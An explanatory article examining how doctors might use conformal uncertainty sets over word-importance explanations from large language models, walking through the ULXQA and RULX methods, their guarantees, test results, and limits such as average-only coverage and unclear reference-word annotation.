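# How doctors should use uncertainty sets over the explanations of large language models

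## What is an explanation uncertainty set, and why would a doctor see one?

An explanation uncertainty set is a short list of words from the description of a patient's case. A large language model, an AI system that produces text in reply to text, answers a question about the case and scores how much each word mattered to the answer. A statistical procedure then keeps the words that score above a cutoff. It sets the cutoff using past cases in which people marked the essential words, so that new sets will contain, on average, at least a chosen share of the words people would mark. Li and Huai (2025), two computer scientists at Iowa State University, introduced the method in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Natural Language Explanations of Large Language Models* and tried it on medical exam questions.

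In one of those questions, a 19-year-old college student is playing football when another player tackles him from the lateral (outer) side of the leg, twisting his knee. The model must choose which of several conditions has most likely occurred. It gives every word of the question an importance score between 0 and 1 ("While" gets 0.01, "occurred" gets 0.05) and picks option A. The resulting set has six words. Four of them, "lateral", "knee", "tackled" and "twisting", are also among the six reference words, which human annotators judged essential to the answer. The set also includes "from" and "occurred", while the remaining reference words are "football" and "injury".

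A doctor will recognise a mechanism of injury in the four shared words. A blow to the outer side of the knee pushes the joint inward and strains the structures on its inner side, including the medial collateral ligament and the medial meniscus. The list therefore looks sensible, but it is less obvious how the doctor treating this student could use it.

### Doctors and language models in late 2026

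Clinical decision support is software that gives clinicians advice or information about a particular patient's diagnosis or treatment. In late 2026, much of it lets the clinician type a question and get an answer from a language model. OpenEvidence, which answers clinicians' questions from the medical literature, is a dominant product of this kind in the United States. Stanford Medicine's *Clinical AI has boomed* (2026) describes doctors who often bypass their institutions' IT departments to use such tools, and a federal regulator, the FDA, that has signalled looser oversight for some categories of decision support software.

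The largest count of this use appeared in the medical journal *JAMA* in October 2026. According to Harvard Medical School's *First Large-Scale Study Shows How Doctors Use AI in Medicine*, the study covered about 950,000 American physicians, physician assistants and nurse practitioners on OpenEvidence. Monthly active users rose from 355 in January 2024 to 703,265 in June 2026. Of the queries, 51.9% concerned clinical decisions, particularly treatment and management, and 13.9% concerned diagnosis. A blog account of the same study, Nonalgorithmic's *When the answer will be there* (2026), adds that 556,200 of the clinicians were physicians and that three of the study's authors work for OpenEvidence. The study did not examine whether the answers were right or whether patients did better.

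Doctors' own reports are consistent with this. In the American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026), 72% of physicians said they use at least one AI application in their practice. (The survey's more prominent figure of 81% also includes physicians who are unsure which tools their practice offers.) The most common use, at 39%, was summarizing research and standards of care. Only 17% used AI to assist with diagnosis, up from 12% in 2024. Questions like the knee question, which asks for a diagnosis from a two-sentence case, are therefore a minority of what doctors ask these systems.

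One reason a doctor might see an explanation uncertainty set is that a vendor could add it to a commercial model whose inner workings nobody outside the company can inspect. The method needs only the model's text output, because the prompt asks for the scores along with the answer. Another reason is that doctors often ask about fields other than their own. Nonalgorithmic reports that between 35% and 88% of the questions in the *JAMA* study fell outside the clinician's field, depending on the specialty, with the highest share in emergency medicine. An emergency physician with a question about a knee ligament cannot always judge the answer from experience, and would have good reason to want some sign of what it is based on.

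### Right, sound, or faithful

"What it rests on" can mean several things, though, and a doctor who reads an answer with its rationale (the model's explanation of its answer in ordinary language) may want to know any of them.

A doctor can first ask whether the answer is right. The student either has a torn meniscus or does not, and a scan can usually settle it. The doctor can also ask whether the rationale is medically sound, that is, whether a competent colleague would accept these facts as reasons for this diagnosis. A third question is whether the rationale had anything to do with how the model reached its answer, a property researchers call faithfulness. *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026), which examines three commercial models on medical reasoning, defines faithfulness as the extent to which a model's explanations truthfully reflect its internal reasoning, and contrasts it with accuracy,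 which concerns only the output.

A model's answer can be correct and its rationale medically sound even if the rationale doesn't describe how the model reached the answer. Suppose the model correctly names a torn medial meniscus and gives a sound explanation, that a blow from the outside forced the joint inward as it twisted. The model could have seen this exam question in training, recalled the answer, and generated the explanation afterwards. If the case were changed so that the tackle came from the inner side, a model that had used the direction of the blow would take the change into account, while one that had relied on memory might repeat its answer with an equally fluent rationale. A doctor could not tell from the first rationale which of these would happen.

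*Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (2026) gives the example of a medical student who has memorised that elderly patients with sudden confusion usually have delirium. The student may do well on multiple-choice exams but runs into trouble with a patient who does not fit the rule. In the paper's test on 150 medical licensing questions, correct answers often had less faithful explanations than incorrect ones, so a doctor cannot infer faithfulness from a good record of answers. *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026), a review of ways to grade clinical reasoning, also calls for a separate grade for faithfulness, since a model can be complete and correct even when its stated reasoning did not cause its answer.

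The reverse combination can still help the doctor. If a model actually based its answer on "football" and overlooked "lateral", and its rationale shows this, the answer may be wrong, but the doctor has a fair chance of noticing the error.

An explanation uncertainty set is measured against reference words. Li and Huai describe these as the words in each past question that annotators judge essential in light of an expert's explanation sentence. Agreement with the annotators is rather weak evidence that the model has picked out medically relevant facts, and this evidence concerns soundness. The calculation does not include whether the model's answer is correct, so a set may match the reference words perfectly even when the diagnosis is wrong.

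The importance scores may not be faithful, meaning they may not reflect which words influenced the model's answer. Li and Huai present them as a measure of how essential each word is for predicting the answer, and say their method can capture "truly influential explanations". But the comparison with human annotators can't show what influenced the model, because the annotators worked from the expert's explanation and had no knowledge of the model's internal workings. The scores also come from asking the model for them, and *Explainability of Large Language Models* (2025), a survey of the field, concludes that simply asking a model to explain itself does not ensure a faithful explanation.

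### Conformal prediction, with diagnoses

The sets get their guarantee from conformal prediction, a family of methods that use past cases with known answers to build sets with a known average error rate. The idea is easiest to follow when the sets contain diagnoses. In *Conformal Prediction for Natural Language Processing*, Campos, Farinhas and colleagues (2024) give the example of a model that reads a clinical report and assigns it a disease. Instead of the single best guess an ordinary classifier would return, a conformal method returns an answer set, which is a set of possible diagnoses built to contain the true one with a chosen probability.

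Suppose a hospital has 99 old reports that the model did not see in training, each with a confirmed diagnosis. These reports are the calibration set. (The number 99 makes the arithmetic easy; Campos and colleagues give about 1,000 as a reasonable size for most purposes.) The hospital also picks a risk level, α, which is the average error it will tolerate. If α is 0.1, the uncertainty set may miss the true diagnosis in one case out of ten on average.

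For each old report, the method takes the probability the model gave to the correct diagnosis and subtracts it from 1, so a high result means the model gave the correct diagnosis a low probability. The method then sorts the 99 results from low to high and takes the one at position (n + 1)(1 − α), where n is the number of calibration cases. With n = 99 and α = 0.1, that is the 90th result. Suppose its value is 0.80. When a new report arrives, the set includes every disease whose own result is 0.80 or less, meaning the model gives it a probability of at least 0.20. If the model gives pneumonia 0.55, heart failure 0.25 and pulmonary embolism 0.15, the doctor sees a set containing pneumonia and heart failure.

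The guarantee assumes that the new case is statistically indistinguishable from the 99 old ones. If so, the result for its true diagnosis is equally likely to land at any of the 100 positions when all the results are sorted. It therefore has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90, in which case the set contains the true diagnosis. Coverage is the statistical term for how often sets contain what they should. By the theorem that Campos and colleagues cite, it is between 1 − α and 1 − α + 1/(n + 1), which here is between 90% and 91%.

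The argument holds even if the model is poor. A poor model will often rate the truth as unlikely, which raises the cutoff and enlarges the sets until they cover the truth as often as the hospital asked. The argument does require exchangeability, the assumption that the new case and the calibration cases could be put in any order without changing their joint distribution. This is weaker than assuming that cases are independent draws from one population, but it can still fail. A hospital that calibrates on young athletes and then uses the cutoff for elderly patients who have fallen at home has no reason to expect 90% coverage. The figure is also an average over cases, so it does not mean that any one patient's set has a 90% chance of containing the truth.

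### From a set of diagnoses to a set of words

Each report in the example above has one true diagnosis, which the answer set either contains or does not. An explanation has no single correct element. The set for the knee question contains four of the six reference words, and it is unclear whether that should count as a hit or a miss.

Li and Huai answer with a matter of degree. For each case they compute a loss, the share of the reference words that the set leaves out:

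loss = 1 − (reference words in the set ÷ all reference words)

For the knee, the loss is 1 − 4/6, or one third. The risk level α now limits the average loss across cases, rather than the frequency of outright misses as it did for diagnoses. With α at 0.45, one of the values in their tests, the sets may leave out up to 45% of the reference words on average. The extension that handles such graded errors is called conformal risk control. Campos and colleagues explain that it reduces to the ordinary guarantee when there is only one true answer, because the loss is then always 0 or 1.

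An explanation set gives a doctor a different kind of information from an answer set. The members of an answer set compete with each other. Pneumonia and heart failure, for example, are competing accounts of the same breathlessness, and the doctor can order a test to tell them apart. In the explanation set, "lateral" and "twisting" are both true of the student, and the doctor, who very likely typed them in, already knew that, so there is nothing to rule out. The words don't single out a diagnosis either, because "lateral", "knee", "tackled" and "twisting" would explain a torn meniscus or a torn ligament equally well.

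Diagnoses and explanations are also checked against different standards. A culture, a scan or the course of the illness can confirm a diagnosis, but the reference words rest only on the annotators' judgment, and two careful annotators might well disagree about "football". The 55% coverage for words therefore measures agreement with a group of annotators, while the 90% coverage for diagnoses measures how often the sets include the patient's actual disease.

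### The claim about doctors

Li and Huai report that the sets are small, averaging fewer than three words in one test, and conclude from this that the method "remains efficient when doctors use these explanation uncertainty sets to make decisions".

In that sentence, "efficient" is a technical term from conformal prediction. Campos and colleagues call a method efficient when its sets are relatively small and when easier cases yield smaller sets than hard ones. Measuring average set size takes only a computer and a file of test questions. Li and Huai measured it using questions from two collections of medical exam and case questions and two models, OpenAI's GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash. For a doctor making a decision, efficiency would depend on how long the doctor takes, which errors the doctor catches or misses, and eventually what happens to the patient. Li and Huai measured none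 of these, because no doctor took part in the tests. They list the small number of datasets and the restriction to text as limitations, but not the absence of doctors.

The claim could still be true, since three words take less time to read than a paragraph, and that might help a doctor between two patients. But it is a claim about people, and a model that performs well has not always improved the performance of the people using it. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a critical review of AI in clinical reasoning, found only one randomized trial of open-ended diagnosis with a language model. Physicians with access to GPT-4 scored 76% and physicians without it 74%, a difference that could easily be due to chance, while the model alone scored 92%. In smaller studies covered by the review, clinicians' accuracy fell sharply when the AI's suggestion was wrong.

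## How is the set built, and how did it perform in tests?

Li and Huai call their method ULXQA. Its main step, choosing a single cutoff score for all later questions, happens before a doctor asks anything. The size of the sets therefore depends on the scores, the error the user tolerates, and the questions used for calibration.

### Asking the model to score words

Li and Huai get the scores by adding an instruction to each question for the model to read it and assign every word an importance score. The model generates the scores as ordinary text, in the same way as its answer.

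This way of asking predates ULXQA. Tanneru, Agarwal and Lakkaraju (2023) had models divide 100 points among the words of a question. In the example they print with the prompt, Jake has 17 peaches, 11 fewer than Steven, and the question is how many Steven has. The word "peaches" gets 60 points and the two names get 20 each, which leaves none for 17 and 11, the numbers that determine the answer.

Tanneru and colleagues tried two ways to measure how certain an explanation is. First, they asked the model to state its confidence in its own explanation. The stated confidence averaged 94.46% across five datasets of arithmetic and commonsense questions, and a figure that is nearly always close to 100% can't help a reader decide which explanations to trust. Second, they reworded a question ten ways, or asked the same question five times with the model's randomness turned up, and checked whether the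 explanations gave the same top three words in the same order. More stable explanations also tended to be more faithful, judging by whether they changed appropriately when the researchers swapped important words for synonyms. The degree of agreement is more useful than stated confidence, but a doctor can't learn from it what share of the important words an explanation is likely to contain.

Another paper, *Understanding the Uncertainty of LLM Explanations* (2025), bases its measure of uncertainty on the topology, or structure, of the model's reasoning. A team that included Li and Huai had already applied conformal prediction to explanations in *Towards Modeling Uncertainties of Self-explaining Neural Networks via Conformal Prediction* (2024). Self-explaining networks make predictions using concepts that people can name, and the team built sets that contain the most important true concepts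 for an image or record at a chosen rate. Commercial language models have no such built-in concepts, so ULXQA uses the words of the question instead.

### Choosing the cutoff

The method controls the size of the sets with a number λ (lambda) between 0 and 1:

set(λ) = all words in the question with an importance score of at least 1 − λ

At λ = 0.2, for example, the set contains the words that score 0.8 or more. Raising λ lowers the cutoff, so the set can only gain words. At λ = 1, the cutoff is 0 and the set contains every word in the question.

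In an invented calibration case, a man of 60 has crushing chest pain that spreads to his jaw when he climbs stairs. Annotators have marked "crushing", "chest", "pain" and "jaw". The model gives "chest" 0.9, "pain" 0.85, "crushing" 0.7, "stairs" 0.65, "jaw" 0.5 and every other word less. At λ = 0.2 the set contains "chest" and "pain", so it misses half of the reference words and the loss is 0.5. At λ = 0.3 "crushing" enters and the loss falls to 0.25. At λ = 0.4 "stairs" enters too, but the loss stays at 0.25 because the annotators did not mark that word and the loss counts only missing reference words. A cardiologist might well have marked "stairs", since pain on exertion is a classic sign of heart disease.

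Now suppose there are nine such calibration cases, and that the user sets α at 0.40, tolerating sets that miss 40% of the reference words on average. Averaging the loss over the nine cases gives:

| λ | Cutoff score | Average share of reference words missed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.52 |
| 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.37 |
| 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.31 |

The natural choice would be λ = 0.3, because 0.37 is below 0.40. But Li and Huai's rule is stricter. It picks the smallest λ that satisfies

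average calibration loss ≤ α − (1 − α)/n

where n is the number of calibration cases. Here the limit is 0.40 − 0.60/9, or 0.333. Of the three values only λ = 0.4 passes, so the cutoff score is 0.6, and every future question will use it.

The subtraction accounts for the new patient, whose reference words nobody has marked. In the worst case, the new set misses all of them and has a loss of 1. At λ = 0.3, the nine known losses add up to 3.33, so the worst-case total is 4.33 and the average over ten cases is 0.433, above the 0.40 limit. At λ = 0.4, the worst-case total is 3.79, so the average stays below 0.40.

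This allowance lowers the limit a lot when there are few marked cases. With nine cases and α = 0.10, the limit is 0, so the sets must include every reference word in calibration. If α is any lower, no cutoff passes, and the method falls back on λ = 1, which shows the doctor the entire question. With 1,000 cases and α = 0.40, the allowance lowers the limit only to 0.3994.

Li and Huai state the rule correctly in their main text, but the algorithm in their appendix compares the average loss with α itself. In the example, it would select λ = 0.3 and a cutoff of 0.7. Comparing the loss with α is the same as running the correct rule with a larger tolerance, α + (1 − α)/(n + 1), which is 0.46 in the example. A user who asked for sets that miss at most 40% on average would be guaranteed only sets that miss at most 46% on average.

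*Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) draws a similar distinction for a related family of methods. The corrected rule gives a guarantee for any number of calibration cases, while the variant that compares directly with α gives one only in the limit of very many cases. The difference would be tiny in Li and Huai's own tests, but if a hospital department marked twenty of its own cases, set α at 0.10, and copied the printed algorithm, its guarantee would be about 14% rather than 10%.

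### Why the average holds

The theorem states that if a new case is exchangeable with the calibration cases, the expected loss of its set is at most α.

The proof uses an ideal λ, which one could find if somebody had marked the new case as well. It is the smallest λ at which the ten losses average no more than 0.40. The λ that the method chose had to meet the same limit with the tenth loss set at its worst possible value, so it is at least as large as the ideal λ. A larger λ can only add words to the set, so the new set misses no more reference words than it would at the ideal λ.

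At the ideal λ, the expected loss is at most 0.40. The ideal λ depends on the ten cases as a group, regardless of which came last. Under exchangeability, the new patient is equally likely to be any of the ten, so the expected loss is the average loss over the ten. The ideal λ is chosen to keep that average at or below 0.40.

As with sets of diagnoses, the guarantee holds even if the scores are poor, because the method enlarges the sets until they miss no more reference words than the guarantee allows.

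The set rule, the loss, the cutoff rule and the proof all come from *Conformal Risk Control* by Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022). In one of their examples, a model gives each pixel in an image of the gut a probability of belonging to a polyp. The set keeps the pixels whose probability is above a cutoff, and the loss is the share of the polyp's pixels that the set misses. With 1,000 calibration images and α = 0.10, the average loss over 1,000 random splits of the data was 0.0987. Li and Huai's own contributions in ULXQA are to replace pixels with words and the vision model's probabilities with prompted scores, and to add a variant for noisy questions.

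The proof relies on the loss ignoring extra words. If a hospital changed the loss to penalize irrelevant words, adding words could raise the loss, and the step from the ideal λ to the chosen one would no longer work. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that, for losses that can rise in this way, the expected loss can come arbitrarily close to its maximum even when the rule is satisfied. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) separates the proof into two parts. A loss that can only fall as words are added keeps the chosen cutoff stable when one case is added to the data, and this stability yields the guarantee. A hospital using a loss that can rise would have to establish stability in some other way.

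Angelopoulos and colleagues also prove that the expected loss is at least α − 2/(n + 1), so the sets are not needlessly cautious. But this result assumes that the cases are independent and that losses don't tend to jump at any particular value of λ. Language models often give round numbers, such as the 0.01 and 0.05 in the knee question, so many words can enter the set at once. The sets may then be somewhat larger than necessary for the guarantee.

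### Questions with noisy wording

Doctors make typing errors and phrase questions loosely, and such questions are not exchangeable with tidy exam questions. Li and Huai therefore offer a second method, RULX, for noisy questions. It gives each word a list of synonyms that includes the word itself, and assumes that noise has replaced at most d words of the original question with words from their lists.

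If the noise changed at most d words, then changing up to d words of the noisy question can recover the original. RULX has the model score the words in every variant that can be made this way. It gives each word its highest score across the variants and keeps the words whose highest score reaches the old cutoff. Because the original question is one of the variants, each of its words scores at least as high as it would have without the noise. The new set therefore contains every word that the set for the clean question would have contained, and cannot miss more reference words than that set would.

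In tests with Gemini 2.0 Flash on noisy MedMCQA questions, changes in wording that would hardly trouble a human reader often pushed ordinary ULXQA's average risk above the chosen level. RULX stayed within that level, with slightly larger sets.

RULX protects only against noise that replaces words with synonyms. If a doctor types "hypotension" instead of "hypertension", the error is not covered, because no sensible list of synonyms would pair the two. Dropping the "no" from "no fever" is not covered either, because it deletes a word rather than replacing one.

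Its cost is a more immediate obstacle. Take a question of 40 words, with four alternatives for each word and at most two changes. There is one variant with no change, there are 40 × 4 = 160 with one change, and there are 780 pairs of words with 4 × 4 = 16 combinations each, which makes 12,480 with two:

1 + 160 + 12,480 = 12,641 variants

To answer one question about one patient, the model has to score the words in all of these variants. Allowing a third change raises the number to 644,961. A 13-word question, about the average length in MedMCQA, has 1,301 variants with two changes, while a 115-word case has 105,341. Scoring a random sample of the variants would take less computation, but the proof fails if the sample omits the original question.

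RULX also draws its words from the lists of synonyms, so the set can contain words that are absent from the patient's note. For example, if the note describes a "sharp" pain, the list might offer "acute" as an alternative. In medicine, an acute pain is one of recent onset, which the note may not have mentioned. A doctor who saw "acute" in the set could mistake it for something the patient had reported.

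### The tests

Li and Huai tested ULXQA on two collections of exam questions. *MedMCQA* (Pal, Umapathi and Sankarasubbu, 2022) contains about 194,000 multiple-choice questions from Indian entrance exams for postgraduate medical training and from mock tests for them. The questions average about 13 words. *MedExpQA* (2024) contains 622 clinical cases from the Spanish exam for resident doctors, with explanations written by volunteer doctors. Its English cases average 115 tokens, which are the words and pieces of words that models process.

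For each collection, Li and Huai fine-tuned GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash (trained them further) on 70% of the training questions and calibrated on the remaining 30%. They then tested the sets on the collection's separate validation questions. They used α = 0.45 and α = 0.8, and averaged the results over ten repeats of the whole procedure.

The average loss stayed at or below α throughout. With Gemini on MedExpQA at α = 0.45, it was 0.44, so the sets contained 56% of the reference words on average. With Gemini on MedMCQA at the same α, the sets averaged 2.99 words. The paper spells out only these two results, and because they come from different collections, they don't show that any one group of sets was both this small and this complete. The other value tested, α = 0.8, is very lenient because it allows sets to miss four out of five reference words on average.

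The theorem predicts an average loss below α, so this result mainly shows that the calibration worked. MedExpQA has only 434 training and 63 validation cases, which leaves about 130 for calibration and 63 for testing. With so few test cases, a difference of 0.01 between the loss and its limit means very little.

The MedMCQA test was slightly harder than it looks, because Li and Huai calibrated on one kind of question and tested on another. Pal and colleagues had divided the questions by exam, so the training questions come from mock tests and online practice series, while the validation questions come from a real national exam. Exchangeability was therefore doubtful, but the loss still stayed within its limit. That is mildly reassuring about small differences between calibration and use, though a mock exam resembles a real exam far more than either resembles a patient's record.

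The size of the sets is more informative, because the theorem doesn't guarantee it. The validation questions in MedMCQA average about 14 words, so a set of 2.99 words is roughly a fifth of the question. A model that scored words at random would have to keep 55% of all words, or between seven and eight, to catch 55% of the reference words. The real scores needed far fewer, so they must carry some information about which words people mark. But a crude rule that discarded words such as "the" and "which" would beat random scores too, and Li and Huai don't compare ULXQA with any simpler method. The sets may also be larger for a long case, since they are small partly because the questions are so short.

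The set for the knee question has six words, twice the average. It includes "occurred", which scored 0.05, but not "While", which scored 0.01. If the displayed scores produced this set, the cutoff was above 0.01 and no higher than 0.05, and the two missing reference words, "football" and "injury", must have scored below "occurred". That order is odd, because "injury" seems more relevant than "occurred" to diagnosing an injured knee. Li and Huai say the result shows "modest redundancy", which is a fair description of the number of extra words but not of the order of the scores.

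The cutoff is so low that a word can enter the set with a score of 0.05 out of 1, so inclusion doesn't mean that the model rated the word highly in absolute terms. A doctor who sees only the words wouldn't know this. Showing the scores as well would at least reveal that some words had barely qualified.

A more serious doubt is where the reference words came from. The papers describing the two collections mention free-text explanations but no marked words in the questions. When describing the marking, Li and Huai cite earlier work on explanations for commonsense questions, but they do not report who marked the medical questions, how many people did it, or how often those people agreed. Their description also implies about 55,000 calibration questions from MedMCQA alone, which would be a lot for people to mark by hand. Perhaps they used a subset, or derived the marks from the explanations automatically.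 Either could be reasonable, but a doctor would want to know whose judgment the marks represent.

The tests seem to have used only text. Li and Huai present their system as one that answers questions about a medical image, and they show the knee question with an image. But Pal and colleagues removed questions that depended on images, and Li and Huai list the restriction to text among their limitations.

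### Old models and newer relatives

Li and Huai published their results in November 2025, but GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash date from 2024 and by late 2026 are well behind the models that doctors are likely to encounter. The theorem applies to any model, but the set sizes do not carry over. A newer model might produce smaller or more relevant sets if it scores words more sensibly, or larger ones if it spreads its scores differently. A cutoff chosen for one model also doesn't work for another, so a vendor that replaces its model has to score the calibration questions again and choose a new cutoff. Li and Huai tested fine-tuned models, so a hospital that uses a commercial model without fine-tuning it would be using a different kind of model.

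No replication of the tests seems to have appeared. The closest follow-up from the same group, *Quantifying and Understanding Uncertainty in Large Reasoning Models* (Li, Zhao and Huai, 2026), builds sets of whole reasoning traces instead of words. It tests them on image-based questions in mathematics and science and leaves medical data for later. Oddly, it cites the 2025 paper among heuristic approaches that lack rigorous statistical guarantees. That is too harsh on ULXQA, whose theorem is sound if its assumptions hold, although "heuristic" fairly describes the scores.

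*Document Summarization with Conformal Importance Guarantees* (Kuwahara, Lin and colleagues, 2025) applies a similar method to selecting sentences for summaries. As in ULXQA, a language model scores importance from 0 to 1, and items above a calibrated cutoff are kept. But the user can ask, for instance, that at least 80% of the important sentences are kept in at least 90% of documents. ULXQA controls only the average, so excellent sets for some patients can make up for useless sets for others.

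Kuwahara and colleagues also discuss who should decide what is important. A doctor and an administrator may want different things from the same hospital notes, and each can mark the calibration documents and get a cutoff to match. An emergency department could likewise have its own physicians mark the words for ULXQA. Kuwahara and colleagues also warn of bias when the same language model scores the sentences and supplies the labels treated as the truth, so it matters where Li and Huai's reference words came from.

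Another line of work judges explanations by the model's own behaviour instead of human marks. *Learning Conformal Explainers for Image Classifiers* (2025) looks for the smallest part of an image that preserves the model's prediction, and calibrates how often this fails. A comparable test for the knee question would remove every word outside the set and check whether the model still chose option A. Li and Huai didn't run such a test, and the result wouldn't affect their guarantee.

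The most similar system in medicine checks summaries of patients' records for omissions. The system, described in *CARE* (Bedi, Lin and colleagues, 2026), flags sentences in the original record that seem important but missing from the summary. Its loss is the share of true omissions that it fails to flag, which has the same form as Li and Huai's loss. But the researchers set a much stricter α of 0.15 and require 95% confidence that the calibrated system meets it. An AI model supplied the labels for calibration, and the researchers compared these with the judgments of two clinicians on 46 documents. On summaries of hospital stays, the labels agreed with the clinicians nearly as well as the clinicians agreed with each other (0.80 against 0.85, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement).

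To meet the stricter standard, the system had to flag more of the original text. It flagged 26% of the sentences in short radiology reports and 62% in records of hospital stays, so a doctor would still have to read most of a hospital record. Summaries and exam questions are different tasks, so these figures don't show how large ULXQA's sets would be at α = 0.15. But they suggest that Li and Huai's three-word sets are small partly because the tolerance was 45%.

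Bedi and colleagues also showed their system's output to clinicians, which Li and Huai did not do. In a preliminary study of 75 reviews, the share of omissions covered during a review rose from 50.4% without the flags to 79.0% with them, and the reviews took no longer. The share that the clinicians themselves detected rose less, from 50.4% to 60.3%, so the system seems to have often flagged missing facts that the clinician still did not report.

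## What does the guarantee promise, and what does a small set mean?

Li and Huai's sets miss at most 45% of the reference words on average across patients when α is 0.45, and at most 80% when α is 0.8. They can miss more for a particular patient. Suppose the sets contain every reference word for 55 of the next 100 patients and none for the other 45. The average loss is then 0.45, so the guarantee holds. With α at 0.8, it would hold even if the sets were complete for only 20 patients and missed everything for the other 80. The doctor could not tell which patients had complete sets, because nobody has marked the reference words in a new case.

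The limit on the average loss also limits how many sets can be bad. At α = 0.45, at most 45% of sets can miss every reference word, and at most 90% can miss half or more, since otherwise the average loss would exceed 0.45. At α = 0.10, these limits are 10% and 20%. A hospital that cares more about bad sets than about the average could use the kind of guarantee that Kuwahara and colleagues give for summaries, which also limits how often a summary falls short.

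Hullman, Wu and colleagues point out in *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) that such guarantees also average over the random choice of calibration cases. A hospital calibrates once, so its long-run average loss may be somewhat worse than α. The typical gap shrinks with the square root of the number of calibration cases, so halving it takes four times as many cases. As a rough illustration, if losses vary by about 0.35 around their average and the hospital has 130 calibration cases, a long-run loss of 0.48 instead of 0.45 would not be unusual.

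Hullman and colleagues also note that applied papers sometimes describe average coverage as "personalized" or "individualized". Li and Huai's statement that "fewer than three words can provide correct explanations for users" could lead readers to a similar mistake, because the theorem doesn't guarantee that any particular set of words is correct.

### Why no method can guarantee it for each patient

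A doctor would prefer a guarantee for the patient in the room. In *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019) imagine a doctor who gives each patient a range for how far a drug will lower their blood pressure, such as 10 to 15 mmHg. The ranges are right for 95% of patients overall, but they could be wrong for every patient under 25 if they are right often enough for older patients. A 20-year-old therefore could not rely on the 95% figure.

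The alternative is to require 95% coverage for each patient, given that patient's age, history and symptoms. Barber and colleagues restate earlier proofs that no method can achieve this without assumptions about the data, unless its predictions are too wide to be useful. When characteristics such as age and blood pressure vary continuously, the calibration set almost never contains a patient exactly like the new one. Data from similar patients help only if we assume that similar patients have similar outcomes. Without that assumption, the new patient could be an exception, so the method has to allow for any outcome, and its prediction intervals have infinite length on average. *Conditional predictive inference with $L^k$-coverage control* (2025) likewise states that a method with this property must produce a trivial prediction set.

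A version of the argument applies to words. Detailed clinical cases rarely repeat exactly, so without further assumptions we can't tell from the calibration cases which words annotators would mark in a new one. They might mark only one word, and it could be any word in the case. To keep the expected loss for that case at 0.45 or below, the method therefore has to include every word with a probability of at least 55%. The set would then contain at least 55% of the case on average, which is about eight words of a 14-word question or 63 words of a 115-word case. Random scores would produce sets of the same size, so a guarantee for every individual case would remove any benefit from the model's scores.

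Statisticians can get closer to individual coverage by collecting a lot of data and assuming that similar patients have similar outcomes. But the guarantee then depends on that assumption, which may be least plausible for unusual patients.

### Guarantees for groups of patients

A hospital might settle for a guarantee that holds within groups. Barber and colleagues consider requiring 95% coverage in every possible group that makes up at least 10% of patients. One crude solution is to raise the overall coverage to 99.5%. Even if all the errors fell in a single group of that size, its error rate would be 5%. Barber and colleagues prove that no method can do essentially better than this kind of solution, so the guarantee requires very wide predictions.

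For word sets, a hospital would have to set α at 0.045 to keep the average loss at or below 0.45 in every group that makes up 10% of patients. With α at 0.45, any group that makes up 45% of patients or less, perhaps everyone over 70, could receive sets with no reference words.

It is much easier to guarantee coverage for a few groups chosen in advance. As *Conformal Prediction Sets with Improved Conditional Coverage using Trust Scores* (2025) explains, if the groups don't overlap, a method can do this by splitting the calibration cases by group and calibrating each group separately. A hospital could have one cutoff for patients under 65 and another for older patients. Each group needs enough marked cases of its own. At α = 0.10, the method would have to show the entire question for a group with only eight. Two sexes, four age bands and ten specialties make 80 groups, so 130 marked cases would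 leave an average of fewer than two per group. Even with enough cases, the guarantee is still an average within the group, and a woman of 70 with two rare diseases may differ greatly from the average woman over 65.

Studies of skin lesions show how coverage can differ between groups. In these studies, a model takes a photograph and returns a set of possible conditions. *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* (Mehrtens, Bucher and Brinker, 2025) gives an invented example in which 95% of patients are white and 5% are black. Coverage of 92% for white patients and 62% for black patients would still satisfy a 90% guarantee. In the paper's own test on seven skin conditions, overall coverage met its target, but coverage was above the target for ordinary moles and below it for every other condition, including melanoma, the most dangerous.

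Lu, Lemay and colleagues (2021), in *Fair Conformal Predictors for Applications in Medical Imaging*, tried separate calibration for six skin types, using 16,577 photographs of 114 conditions. At α = 0.1, this made coverage slightly more equal across skin types, with their measure of the difference falling from 0.026 to 0.024, but it made set sizes much less equal, with the matching measure rising from 3.5 to 9.7. The lightest and darkest skin types had the largest sets, and the darkest made up only about 4% of the photographs. If explanation sets behaved similarly, a doctor who found small sets reassuring would be reassured more often about some groups of patients than about others.

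Bhattacharyya, Pal and Chakraborti (2025), in *Conformal uncertainty quantification to evaluate predictive fairness of foundation AI model*, used conformal sets to test the fairness of a Google dermatology model. They applied the model to one collection of photographs of mostly white patients and another of Asian patients. Overall coverage was close to their 80% target. In the first collection, most sets contained one or two conditions.

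To compare groups, the researchers reported how often the true condition was one of the two most probable in the set. In the first collection, this happened in 80% to 100% of cases for each condition, among men and women and in three age bands. In the second, it happened in roughly 70% to 90%. These results are fairly encouraging, but they don't show whether coverage reached 80% in each group, because a set with the true condition in third place covers the truth but fails this test. The second collection doesn't record age or sex, so the researchers could not compare those groups among the Asian patients. They also write that the method provides "a confidence bound for each patient", which is the misreading that Hullman and colleagues warn about. The size of a set may indicate that a photograph is difficult, but the 80% guarantee applies to the population as a whole, not to each patient.

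Coverage may also vary by medical specialty. Testoni and Calixto (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, built answer sets for multiple-choice clinical questions, aiming for 90% coverage. For one biomedical model, coverage ranged from 86.2% in infectious diseases to 92.4% in cardiology and paediatrics. Each specialty had at most 145 questions, so chance could explain much of that spread.

Li and Huai do not break down their results by group. They note that neither of their question collections describes its patients' demographics. But many *MedExpQA* cases state the patient's age and sex in the text, so a rough comparison would be possible.

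### Who decided which words were essential?

Better coverage is only useful if the reference words are the right ones. For the marking of these words, Li and Huai cite *Explanations for CommonsenseQA* by Aggarwal, Mandowara and colleagues (2021), which is not about medicine. It covers about 11,000 everyday questions, such as where a frisbee in play is likely to be (in the air). Annotators at a private firm wrote facts that support the right answer and facts that rule out the wrong ones, then combined them into a short explanation. The paper describes no marking of words in the questions. It says the annotators were told to avoid repeating material from the question and answer choices in their explanations, which would make such explanations a poor guide to which words of the question matter.

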